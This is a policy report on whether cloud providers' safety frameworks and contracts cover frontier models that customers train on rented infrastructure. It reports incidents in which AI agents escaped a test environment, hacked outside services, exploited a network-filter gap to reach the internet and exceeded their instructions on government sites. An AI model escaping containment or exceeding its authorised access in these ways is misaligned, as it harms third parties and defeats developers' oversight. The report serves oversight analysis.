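*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) describes one use of the framework, in which Amazon tested Nova Premier for the three dangers and concluded that it was safe to release. According to the October report, Amazon also had outside specialists check the model, with Nemesys Insights covering CBRN weapons and METR covering automated AI research.

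In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was retiring most of the main Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, which it calls a "frontier open-weights model". By that description, Amazon's framework applies to Ergo, so Amazon has to test it before deployment and publish information about the testing with the launch.

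Amazon's framework requires tests of Ergo because Amazon developed it, but does not cover models that customers train on Amazon's cloud. In Amazon's own results, on tasks drawn from its businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic uses Amazon as its primary training provider, so the most capable models that Amazon helps to produce are probably Anthropic's.

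Amazon has also made a broader statement about safety, but it didn't extend the framework. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that models should be released only after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards, and that there would be risks if the industry as a whole failed to do this, according to IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026). The statement wasn't limited to Amazon's models, but it concerned release rather than training. The spokesperson wanted the industry and governments to develop protections together, and the statement gives Amazon no specific duty to check what its cloud customers are doing.

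### Google's framework

Google decides whether its framework covers a model by comparing it with Google's other models. The glossary of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" implies that the model is one of Google's. Google DeepMind says this more directly on *Frontier safety*, the web page that lists its versions of the framework: "We call our most powerful foundation models 'frontier models'."

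Google's framework compares a model with Google's other models, while the Seoul commitments compare it with the most advanced models anywhere. Google's best model would therefore still count as frontier if Google fell behind its competitors, but a customer's model could fall outside the framework despite being the most capable in the world.

The definition also clarifies some looser passages. Google writes that it aims to inform governments if "a model" reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This covers only Google's own models, not a customer's dangerous model that Google discovers on its cloud, because the glossary applies the same definition to "Frontier AI Models" and plain "Models".

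Google's main thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no protection. In April 2026 Google introduced lower "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The framework covers misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and risks from models that speed up AI research or undermine human control.

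Google's timetable is looser than Microsoft's. Google promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It runs a lighter check after later rounds of post-training and repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to put the earlier conclusion in doubt. Google also assesses risks at other points during development "as appropriate", but doesn't commit to testing at fixed stages of pre-training.

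If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google has to protect the weights from theft or tampering. Before releasing the model outside the company, it also has to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Training the model further doesn't require these safeguards, and the main condition is adequate security. Google's own staff make all of these decisions. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, but found its governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

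#### Safeguards that depend on the whole field

Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, Google repeatedly acknowledges that acting alone may achieve little. It writes that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also recommends minimum security levels for the whole field, but expects them to be of limited use if others don't follow them.

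The reasoning is sound for stolen weights. If Google and another developer both have models that could help build a biological weapon, but only Google secures its model well, a thief can steal the other developer's model, so Google's security does not make the world much safer.

Google makes its most demanding recommendation for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team researching how to improve AI. It recommends protection modelled on the fourth of the security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, and says the whole field "must" adopt it. It suggests measures including isolating the model's weights, improving data centre security and further hardening the infrastructure.

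A developer that trains on Google's cloud can't do all of this by itself. Anthropic can control its accounts and encryption keys, but it can't redesign Google's buildings or the lower layers of Google's machines. A tenant can reach the level that Google recommends to everyone only if Google provides part of the protection. As a host, Google could address the problem it describes by offering that level of security to all frontier tenants or requiring them to use it.

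The framework doesn't commit Google to do either. Google recommends the standard to the field but doesn't promise it to customers, and could fairly reply that tenants should choose their own security. Even if Google did impose the standard, better security would keep a dangerous model from being stolen without revealing that it was dangerous, and Google still wouldn't have to test the model.

#### Rivals' models as a yardstick

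Google does take other companies' models into account when it judges how much risk its own would add. For example, if a new Gemini model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, Google can consider whether a competitor already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, releasing Gemini is less likely to increase the danger much, because attackers could use the competitor's model anyway.

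This means that if Anthropic trained a model on Google's chips and released it with weaker protection than Gemini has, Google could count that model's existence in favour of releasing Gemini, even though its own cloud had helped produce it. The framework wouldn't have required Google to check the model at any stage of its training.

The comparison is only one of several factors that Google may consider, and it includes only publicly available models, so an unfinished training run can't affect the result. It is also a sensible way to assess added risk, and Microsoft and Amazon do something similar. Microsoft considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information", and Amazon sets its CBRN and cyber thresholds by the help a model gives beyond public research and tools. All three companies can therefore include a customer's finished model in the baseline for judging their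 own, without any duty to examine it during training.

### Four cases under the three frameworks

The table shows how the frameworks apply to a model the cloud company develops, a third-party model it fine-tunes, a customer's frontier training run on a rented cluster, and a customer's job on a managed fine-tuning service.

| Does the framework require a test? | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
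| The company's own model | Yes, if frontier laws apply to it, at four points and then every six months | Yes, if Amazon considers it frontier, during training and before deployment | Yes, if it is near or above other Google models, before first outside release |
| Third-party model that the company fine-tunes | Yes, above a third of the base model's FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the base is unknown | Unclear; only if the result counts as "developed by Amazon" | Probably not, unless the new training gives the model most of its abilities |
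| Customer's frontier run on a rented cluster | No | No | No |
| Customer's job on a managed fine-tuning service | Not normally, but fine-tuning can prompt a new assessment of a deployed model | No, but Amazon trains its own models to resist malicious fine-tuning | No, but tests of Google's models allow for later enhancement |

The second row is uncertain for Amazon and Google because neither has an equivalent of the one-third rule. If Amazon took an open-weights model and trained it heavily, Amazon could plausibly count as the developer of the result. The case would be weaker if it only lightly adjusted the model for one of its shopping tools. Amazon doesn't explain how much training would make it the developer.

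Google's glossary defines two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. By that test, a lightly fine-tuned version of another company's model would still be that company's model. Very heavy further training might turn it into a new model that counts as Google's, but the framework gives no figure for how much.

Of the things customers do, the frameworks come closest to covering managed fine-tuning. Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment if a deployed model's risks change materially, and one of its examples is letting people fine-tune the model. Before letting customers fine-tune one of its frontier models, Microsoft might therefore have to consider what they could turn it into. That assessment would cover the model and the fine-tuning option, but it wouldn't involve checking every customer's job.

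The one-third rule would almost never apply to training on Microsoft's managed service, even if one argues that Microsoft "fine-tunes" the model there, because few if any jobs would come near 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That argument has some basis, since Microsoft's software runs the job, but the customer chooses the data and the purpose.

Amazon aims to train its models so that a malicious customer can't easily undo their safety training by fine-tuning them. Google tries to test its models with tools and enhancements that others might later add. Both approaches address customers' changes before customers make them, which suits a service with thousands of small jobs. Neither approach helps when a customer fine-tunes a third-party model, because the cloud provider didn't train the original.

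Nova Forge, which Amazon announced in December 2025 (Amazon, 2025), is harder to classify because the models built with it are partly Amazon's work and partly the customer's. It lets organisations build their own variants of Nova by adding their data early in training, when it can influence the model more than it would in ordinary fine-tuning. If that data gave a variant a dangerous ability that Nova lacked, Amazon's earlier tests of Nova wouldn't have found it.

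A broad reading of "developed by Amazon" might cover the customer's variant, since Amazon supplies the partly trained model and the service. The phrase fits better if the customer makes only small changes to a model that Amazon has already tested. Amazon's promise to retest before "major updates" doesn't settle whether the variant is covered, because it applies to deployed models and seems to refer to Amazon's own updates. Amazon could extend its framework to such variants fairly easily, because it knows the starting model and provides the training process.

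Ergo's weights are public, so a customer can copy them to a rented cluster on any cloud and train the model further without using a managed service. Amazon has to test Ergo as its own model, but it can't supervise every altered copy. If the customer uses Azure, Microsoft's one-third rule won't apply, because the customer is doing the fine-tuning.

### Other signatories with cloud businesses

The other signatories with cloud businesses show little sign of going further. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have both published frameworks. According to METR, companies with such frameworks usually set capability thresholds and evaluate whether models are approaching them. That approach suits a developer with access to the model, and METR's description mentions no duty to examine cloud customers' training. A general description could miss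 an unusual clause in one company's framework, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the Microsoft, Amazon and Google frameworks.

IBM published only a summary of its existing AI governance, so it has fewer commitments it could extend to customers' training than the companies that have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

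## Which safety reviews a cloud customer's model does undergo

Although the cloud company's framework doesn't cover a customer's model, the customer may assess the model under its own framework, and a cloud company that wants to sell the finished model may check it first. Only the customer's review can take place during training. Anthropic and OpenAI both have frameworks for such reviews, but neither framework gives the cloud provider a formal role.

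### Anthropic's rules for its own models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, relies mainly on Risk Reports published every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic presents evidence about what its models can do, describes its safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. The reports cover the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A model still training on Amazon's chips would normally be in neither group, unless Anthropic was already using an early version internally.

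Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied assessments more closely to training. From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The current policy has no such schedule.

Anthropic's own officials are responsible for decisions about development. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and the officer and the chief executive have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that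 other companies' models already pose.

If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has promised to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must delay development until it can make that argument or no longer has a significant lead. It can also pause whenever it thinks this is wise.

The company that owns the data centre has no part in these decisions. Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 Anthropic employees, the board and the trust, and to outside reviewers when Anthropic commissions a review. Amazon can read the public version, as anyone can. The clause most relevant to a cloud provider requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. This covers Anthropic's contract with Amazon but gives Amazon no right to review Claude.

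Amazon, Google and Microsoft couldn't serve as the outside reviewer either, the only role in which an outsider would see nearly everything. Anthropic requires that a reviewing organisation have no financial interest in the company, and all three own its shares. The rule is a sensible protection against biased reviews, and Anthropic could still share test results with a cloud provider privately.

Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The logs would reveal far more about a training run than Amazon can learn from billing records, but the policy describes them as an internal safeguard and does not provide for sharing them with a cloud provider.

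A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, covers Anthropic's legal duties. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026), this framework also addresses cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the protection of model weights. The same page lists the outside organisations that have tested Anthropic's models, including METR and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, but no cloud provider.

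### OpenAI's rules for its own models

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a stronger rule for unfinished models, but that rule applies only at the highest capability threshold. A model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also add safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

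In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rule on development applied while Astra was training at Oracle's Texas campus, just as it would have on Azure, because the rule applies whichever cloud OpenAI uses, unlike a cloud provider's review.

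Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance. Unlike its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's, depends on compute thresholds set in law.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had to decide in the autumn of 2026 whether to stop its most important training. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks after the hacks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its results, were still on hold.

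The next incident happened on 20 September, during a run that trained an AI agent to search for information. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up and used it to reach a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It explained that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident had exposed a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further attacks.

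OpenAI dates the pause from the day of the incident, but the wider halt may have started later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on Friday 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI was therefore under public pressure as well as responding to the fault in its controls. The pause ended on 1 October.

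Condon and IANS both say OpenAI decided to pause, and neither reports that a cloud provider asked for the pause, approved it or helped decide when to end it. A provider may have played some part in private, for instance by helping to trace the agent's connections. But OpenAI's published reasons concern its own safety case, network filter and monitoring. A cloud provider might have noticed a cluster connecting to the internet, but rented clusters ordinarily do that. To recognise this as a safety failure, the provider would also have needed to know that OpenAI's case for continuing depended on there being no connection.

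OpenAI has since strengthened its own control over training. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still writing the framework for this and described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, it was running frontier training without live internet access and had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

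The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop expensive training on safety grounds without pressure from its cloud provider, but weaker evidence that developers will do so when they should, because each one applies its own standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that OpenAI had slowed down while Anthropic said it didn't need to. Amazon had contracts to supply training capacity to both companies, which were its two largest AI customers. Its framework did not require it to take a position when they disagreed about the need for caution.

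### Weights that depend on the host's staff and buildings

Cloud providers have no formal role in their customers' safety reviews, but customers can't keep some of their safety promises without the providers' help. For example, a developer that promises to protect its model weights from theft has to rely on the provider that runs the data centre.

In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised more than its cloud providers could deliver. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams", who might try to steal the weights of its more dangerous models. Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had copies of Claude's weights in ordinary data centres, from which they served the model to customers.

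The argument then depended on physical access. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered staff to steal the weights, the staff could reach the machines, alter the access logs or redirect Anthropic's traffic to a machine they had prepared. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights fairly easily. Anthropic had published a paper on the protections needed to prevent this, and most of them weren't standard practice in data centres.

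Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. His complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific promise about a class of attackers but in practice left out three of the companies with the strongest motive.

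#### Whether a cloud provider's employee is an insider

Anthropic's reply depended on the word "insider". According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the security standard in May 2025. The policy defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, first replied that the company applied the standard to cloud environments without exceptions. He later said the May change answered Habryka's concern.

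Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also considered the scenario out of scope. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems whether they work for Anthropic or a partner, and doubted that large cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their customers. Habryka answered that nearly everyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader meaning would raise the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

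Karnofsky clarified that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that most of them worked at Anthropic. This made the number much smaller, but it also weakened the defence. Habryka pointed out that a data centre executive who could enter the building but had no authorised access to the weights would no longer be an insider. The exclusion therefore wouldn't apply, and Anthropic would need protection against that person.

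Another participant defended the cloud companies on technical grounds. AWS designed Nitro, the system that runs its rented machines, so that even its most privileged staff have no way to log in and read customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps that undermined the claim. Physical access to a server is therefore different from the ability to read its data. Habryka accepted the distinction but replied that attackers with unrestricted access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

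The post makes a convincing case that Anthropic depends on its cloud providers, but its claim that Anthropic broke its own policy is less certain. That claim requires both a narrow reading of "insider" and a judgement about how well the hardware would resist an attack, which neither side could settle in public. The post also concerned machines that serve finished models. Training normally takes place at fewer sites, so fewer people could reach the weights, but the weights still pass through chips the cloud company owns.

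#### How Anthropic has changed its promise

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it and dropped the disputed list of attackers. Anthropic now promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It moved the more demanding security goals into recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to meeting alone. The new version still doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's employee counts as an insider.

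One of those recommendations affects hosting. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". No such regime exists yet, but if Google and Anthropic both belonged to one, Anthropic could meet the recommendation without treating Google as a potential thief, although it should still guard against malicious individuals with access.

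For now, Anthropic relies on contracts that require vendors hosting its data or infrastructure to maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications, according to its page on voluntary commitments. Anthropic therefore demands evidence about Amazon's security, but Amazon has no published right to evidence about Anthropic's model.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes that governments legally require "inference providers", which host and run AI models, to secure the systems they control. The proposal also names developers, deployers and users, but it has no separate category for companies that host training. Like Google's security recommendations, the requirement would protect a model's weights but would not reveal what the model can do.

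### What cloud companies check before they sell a model

The other review happens when a cloud company prepares to sell a customer's finished model, and the clearest account of one comes from Amazon. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026), chief information security officer Amy Herzog explained how the company had prepared to offer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. Amazon's AI red team worked with Anthropic to improve the model's guardrails, which are meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. When a guardrail is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Herzog said the main aim was to keep attackers from using the model for "deep vulnerability research", the search for unknown flaws in software.

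Herzog wrote that Fable 5 would be available on Bedrock "again" the next day, so the work she described came after an earlier release to Amazon's customers as well as after training. Amazon had also tried the related Mythos model through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations early access so that they can strengthen their defences. Amazon learned about a dangerous ability early, but as an invited user. Microsoft or any other participant could have learned the same without hosting any of the training.

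The post shows that Amazon's security staff can influence how a customer's model reaches the public. It doesn't describe a standard that every model on Bedrock has to meet or say that the red team will examine the next one, and Amazon's framework doesn't require such a standard or review. Amazon is also under commercial pressure to move quickly. Herzog noted that customers want new models on Bedrock as soon as possible after release.

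The checks that Microsoft and Google have described mostly cover the model's security as software. In March 2025 Microsoft said that it checked prominent models for malware, known vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and signs of tampering before adding them to its Azure catalogue. It also said that it tested some models more extensively, and that it had red-teamed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 before listing it. Google's 2025 documentation described vulnerability scans of the software that runs models in its Model Garden, and checks that the files from featured partners were authentic.

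Such scans protect the cloud company's customers from a compromised file, but they wouldn't reveal that an uncompromised model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Red-teaming might, but a cloud company that begins it just before listing a model is too late to influence how the developer trained it. If Amazon found a serious problem in a new Claude model, it could ask Anthropic for better guardrails or leave the model off Bedrock, though other companies could still sell it.

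### How cloud companies monitor a model's use

After a model goes on sale, the cloud company monitors how customers use it. Amazon revised its terms for this monitoring in June 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. For certain models, Bedrock now stores customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, solely to detect violations of Amazon's rules or the model developer's. If Amazon detects a possible violation, it may review the stored material.

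For some Anthropic models, customers must also consent to Amazon sharing their content and related data with Anthropic, which then checks for abuse itself. Amazon thus has a formal way to send Anthropic information about how people use Claude, but its Bedrock terms don't create a way for Anthropic to tell Amazon how the next Claude is developing.

In 2025, Microsoft by default stored prompts and answers from OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days, but approved customers could opt out. According to Google's documentation, the company automatically screened use of its own Gemini models and then logged suspicious prompts.

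This monitoring can catch someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack. It can also reveal a weakness in the guardrails that earlier tests missed, which the developer can then fix. But it works only when prompts and answers pass through a service the cloud company runs. When Anthropic's researchers query an unfinished Claude on their own rented cluster, those exchanges don't go through Bedrock, so Bedrock's abuse detection doesn't apply.

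### The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once came closer to a joint review by host and customer. In safety policies published before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. The board reviewed models above capability thresholds that the two companies had agreed on, before their first release or use in further products. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests. GPT-4 was one of the models reviewed.

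OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Azure, so the board did review a frontier model that a customer had trained on Microsoft's cloud. But the review was tied to the model's release, and Microsoft took part as a close partner that was about to build the model into its own products. A developer that only rented a cluster from Microsoft had no comparable arrangement.

One of the board's own members also skipped its review. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft, the cloud provider, had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, using an early form of GPT-4, before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it.

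It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. When Microsoft and OpenAI announced their revised partnership in October 2025, they described a new expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, but didn't mention the board. Condon and IANS don't report any role for the board in the 2026 pause. A joint veto would be more awkward now than in 2021, because OpenAI also sells its models through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft could use a safety objection to delay its competitors' products.

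### Developers that neither review reaches

A developer with no published framework hasn't told the public what would make it stop training. It may still test its models carefully, but outsiders have no promise to hold it to. If it rents computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, no published framework requires a safety test during training.

Mistral, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by late 2025. In February 2024 Microsoft announced that it would supply Azure computing power for training Mistral's main models and sell those models through its Azure catalogue. Selling the models at least gave Microsoft a chance to examine them after training. Inflection, another signatory without a framework, had also trained models on Azure.

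Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, could avoid even a marketplace review. Google announced in 2025 that the company would use Google's AI chips for its research, and the company doesn't appear to have published a safety framework. Sutskever said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before then. As long as it keeps to that plan, Google will have no model from the company to list, and so no reason to review one.

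## What cloud contracts let a provider check, refuse or stop

When no published framework requires a safety test of a customer's model, the cloud company can still rely on its contract with the customer. The public contracts give a provider much more power to stop a customer than to see what the customer is doing, but few grounds for stopping a dangerous training run. AWS and Google Cloud each have an acceptable-use policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do, and neither policy lists training a dangerous model.

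### What customers may not do

AWS's acceptable-use policy, last updated in July 2021, prohibits customers from using its services for illegal or fraudulent activity or for child sexual exploitation. Customers also may not use them to violate other people's rights, encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm, attack computer systems, or send spam. Training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon breaks none of these rules, as long as the training is legal and the developer doesn't encourage anyone to use the model that way.

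The rule against attacking computer systems could apply during training if a model hacked another company, as OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. An AWS customer would probably be in breach even if nobody intended the attack, because the public AWS Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not. But training a model with the same hacking ability wouldn't break the rule if the model stayed in its test environment.

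Google Cloud has a longer list with much the same content. It prohibits illegal activity, malware, interference with Google's services and spam, and it applies these rules to AI agents too. The only rule about weapons bars customers of Google's mapping service from using it to assist in the unlawful use of weapons, and that rule doesn't cover rented chips. Google also leaves the checking largely to customers. In a version of its contract for American public bodies, Google requires the customer to ensure that its own use and its users' use comply.

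Microsoft's rules sound broader. Microsoft (2025) says its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct prohibit any use of its cloud and AI services that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law forbids. But training a model doesn't usually harm anyone by itself. The harm comes later, if someone misuses or steals the model or it escapes its developer's control, so Microsoft would have to argue that this wording lets it stop a training run before any harm occurs.

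### AI rules that miss a rented cluster

AWS has a stricter set of rules for AI, but they don't apply to a developer that rents chips and runs its own training software. The AWS Responsible AI Policy, published in January 2025, covers only AI and machine-learning services "that we provide", including other companies' models that AWS offers. It prohibits intentional disinformation, deliberate circumvention of safety filters, and the use of AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human control. It also requires customers to explain their intended uses if AWS asks.

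The policy therefore applies to a shop that uses Bedrock to answer emails but not to a developer training a frontier model on a rented cluster. It would probably apply if the developer trained the model with one of AWS's managed machine-learning services, and AWS could then ask what the model was for. Even then, none of the policy's prohibitions concerns the abilities a model acquires in training.

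AWS also promises, in its Service Terms of May 2026, not to access or use a model that a customer has fine-tuned on Bedrock, except to run the service or comply with the law. AWS's own software does the training in this case, so the contract is more of an obstacle to testing the model than the technology is.

The same terms do bar customers from using AWS's AI services to generate material for the express purpose of training another model, unless a particular service permits it. This appears to protect the services from imitation, since the clause also mentions developing "a substantially similar AI model or service". It restricts where a developer gets its training data, regardless of how dangerous the resulting model may be.

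AWS also bans cryptocurrency mining on all its services, including rented machines. This contract rule covers a type of computation regardless of whether it harms anyone. AWS could write a similar rule for frontier training, such as requiring customers to notify it of runs above a certain size. It may change its public agreement and policies at any time by posting a new version, although a customer with its own negotiated contract might not have to accept the change.

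### What AWS may check

AWS promises in its Customer Agreement not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. A developer's weights, code and training data almost certainly count as "content". If AWS's safety staff were worried about a training run, they couldn't copy the latest saved weights and test them without the customer's permission.

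Providers could instead ask customers for information. AWS may investigate any suspected breach of its acceptable-use policy, and may consider the customer's own measures for preventing prohibited activity. It can also require customers to provide information "as reasonably requested by us to verify your compliance with the Agreement". Of AWS's public terms, this is the closest to a right to see a customer's safety tests.

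AWS can request information only to check compliance with the agreement. If a developer's model attacked another company, AWS could reasonably demand logs, an explanation and perhaps the results of tests of the model's hacking ability. But if AWS asked out of general concern for test results on whether the model could help make biological weapons, the developer could reply that no term of the agreement depended on those results. AWS would find it even harder to justify asking for a copy of the model's weights.

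The promise of privacy doesn't cover the names and tags that customers give their cloud resources, or their access rules and permissions, because these aren't content under the Service Terms. Customers must also provide accurate and complete information when they register or ask for higher usage limits. A cloud company could ask a new customer at that point what it plans to train, and refuse the capacity if the company objects to the plan.

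AWS also promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to the customer's account, to compete with that customer's products. That promise addresses part of Anthropic's worry about what its cloud providers could learn, but Anthropic would still have to trust Amazon to keep a reviewer's findings away from the staff who develop Amazon's own models.

### How AWS and Google can stop a customer

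AWS has several ways to interrupt or end a customer's service under its public terms.

| What AWS may do | When | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend some or all services | It reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could expose them to liability, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or could be fraudulent; or the customer is in material breach, behind on payments or insolvent | Takes effect as soon as AWS notifies the customer |
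| Remove or block content | It reasonably believes that the content breaks the law, infringes others' rights or violates a material term | Two business days for the customer to act first, or none if the content is illegal or threatens the services |
| End the contract after grounds for suspension arise | The customer can't fix the problem, or hasn't done so within 30 days of suspension | Takes effect as soon as AWS notifies the customer |
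| End the contract for legal reasons | To comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities" | Takes effect as soon as AWS notifies the customer |
| End the contract for any reason | No grounds needed | At least 30 days |

The suspension power is the most useful for stopping a dangerous training run, because AWS doesn't have to show that the customer broke a rule. AWS could argue that a developer training a model with strong hacking abilities poses a security risk to third parties. This argument would be good if the model had already tried to escape, but weaker if the developer kept it well isolated. The risk has to come from the customer's "use of the Services", and the customer could say its use was safe even if the model would be dangerous elsewhere. In either case, AWS would need enough evidence to make its decision reasonable, and it has few ways to get it without the customer's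 help.

Ending the contract on 30 days' notice avoids the argument but gives the developer time to move its weights to another provider. After such a termination, AWS keeps the developer's content for another 30 days and lets the developer retrieve it if its bills are paid, so the developer would have about two months in total. If AWS ended the contract because of an unresolved breach or security risk, the developer wouldn't have this right to retrieve its content, though it might already have copies elsewhere.

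AWS's public terms make it easier for a government to get a training run stopped than to see the model. AWS can end a contract immediately if a government requests it, but it promises to disclose customer content only when the law or a binding order requires it. An official worried about a training run could therefore ask AWS to stop it without first getting an order, and the terms would let AWS agree.

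AWS would owe the customer little under those terms for interrupting a training run, because they exclude liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services. The customer also still owes any fees it incurs during a suspension. Losing future business would cost Amazon more.

Google Cloud can also suspend or terminate services if a customer breaks its acceptable-use policy. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, when Google suspends a project (the unit customers use to organise their cloud resources), it shuts down the project's workloads and users lose access. A training run in that project would stop, and the developer couldn't reach any weights stored there.

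### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In 2025, Microsoft used such powers against a large and politically important customer, the Israeli military. On 6 August that year, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to a later Guardian account, which appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the system collected millions of calls a day. Sources put the collection, held in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, at up to 8,000 terabytes.

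Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. For that investigation, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and an outside firm did additional fact-finding. The Guardian's report contained what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations", and on 15 August the company opened a formal review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm.

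The reviewers worked only from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages (Smith, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had not accessed the ministry's content at any point, because it respects its customers' privacy. The records still contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

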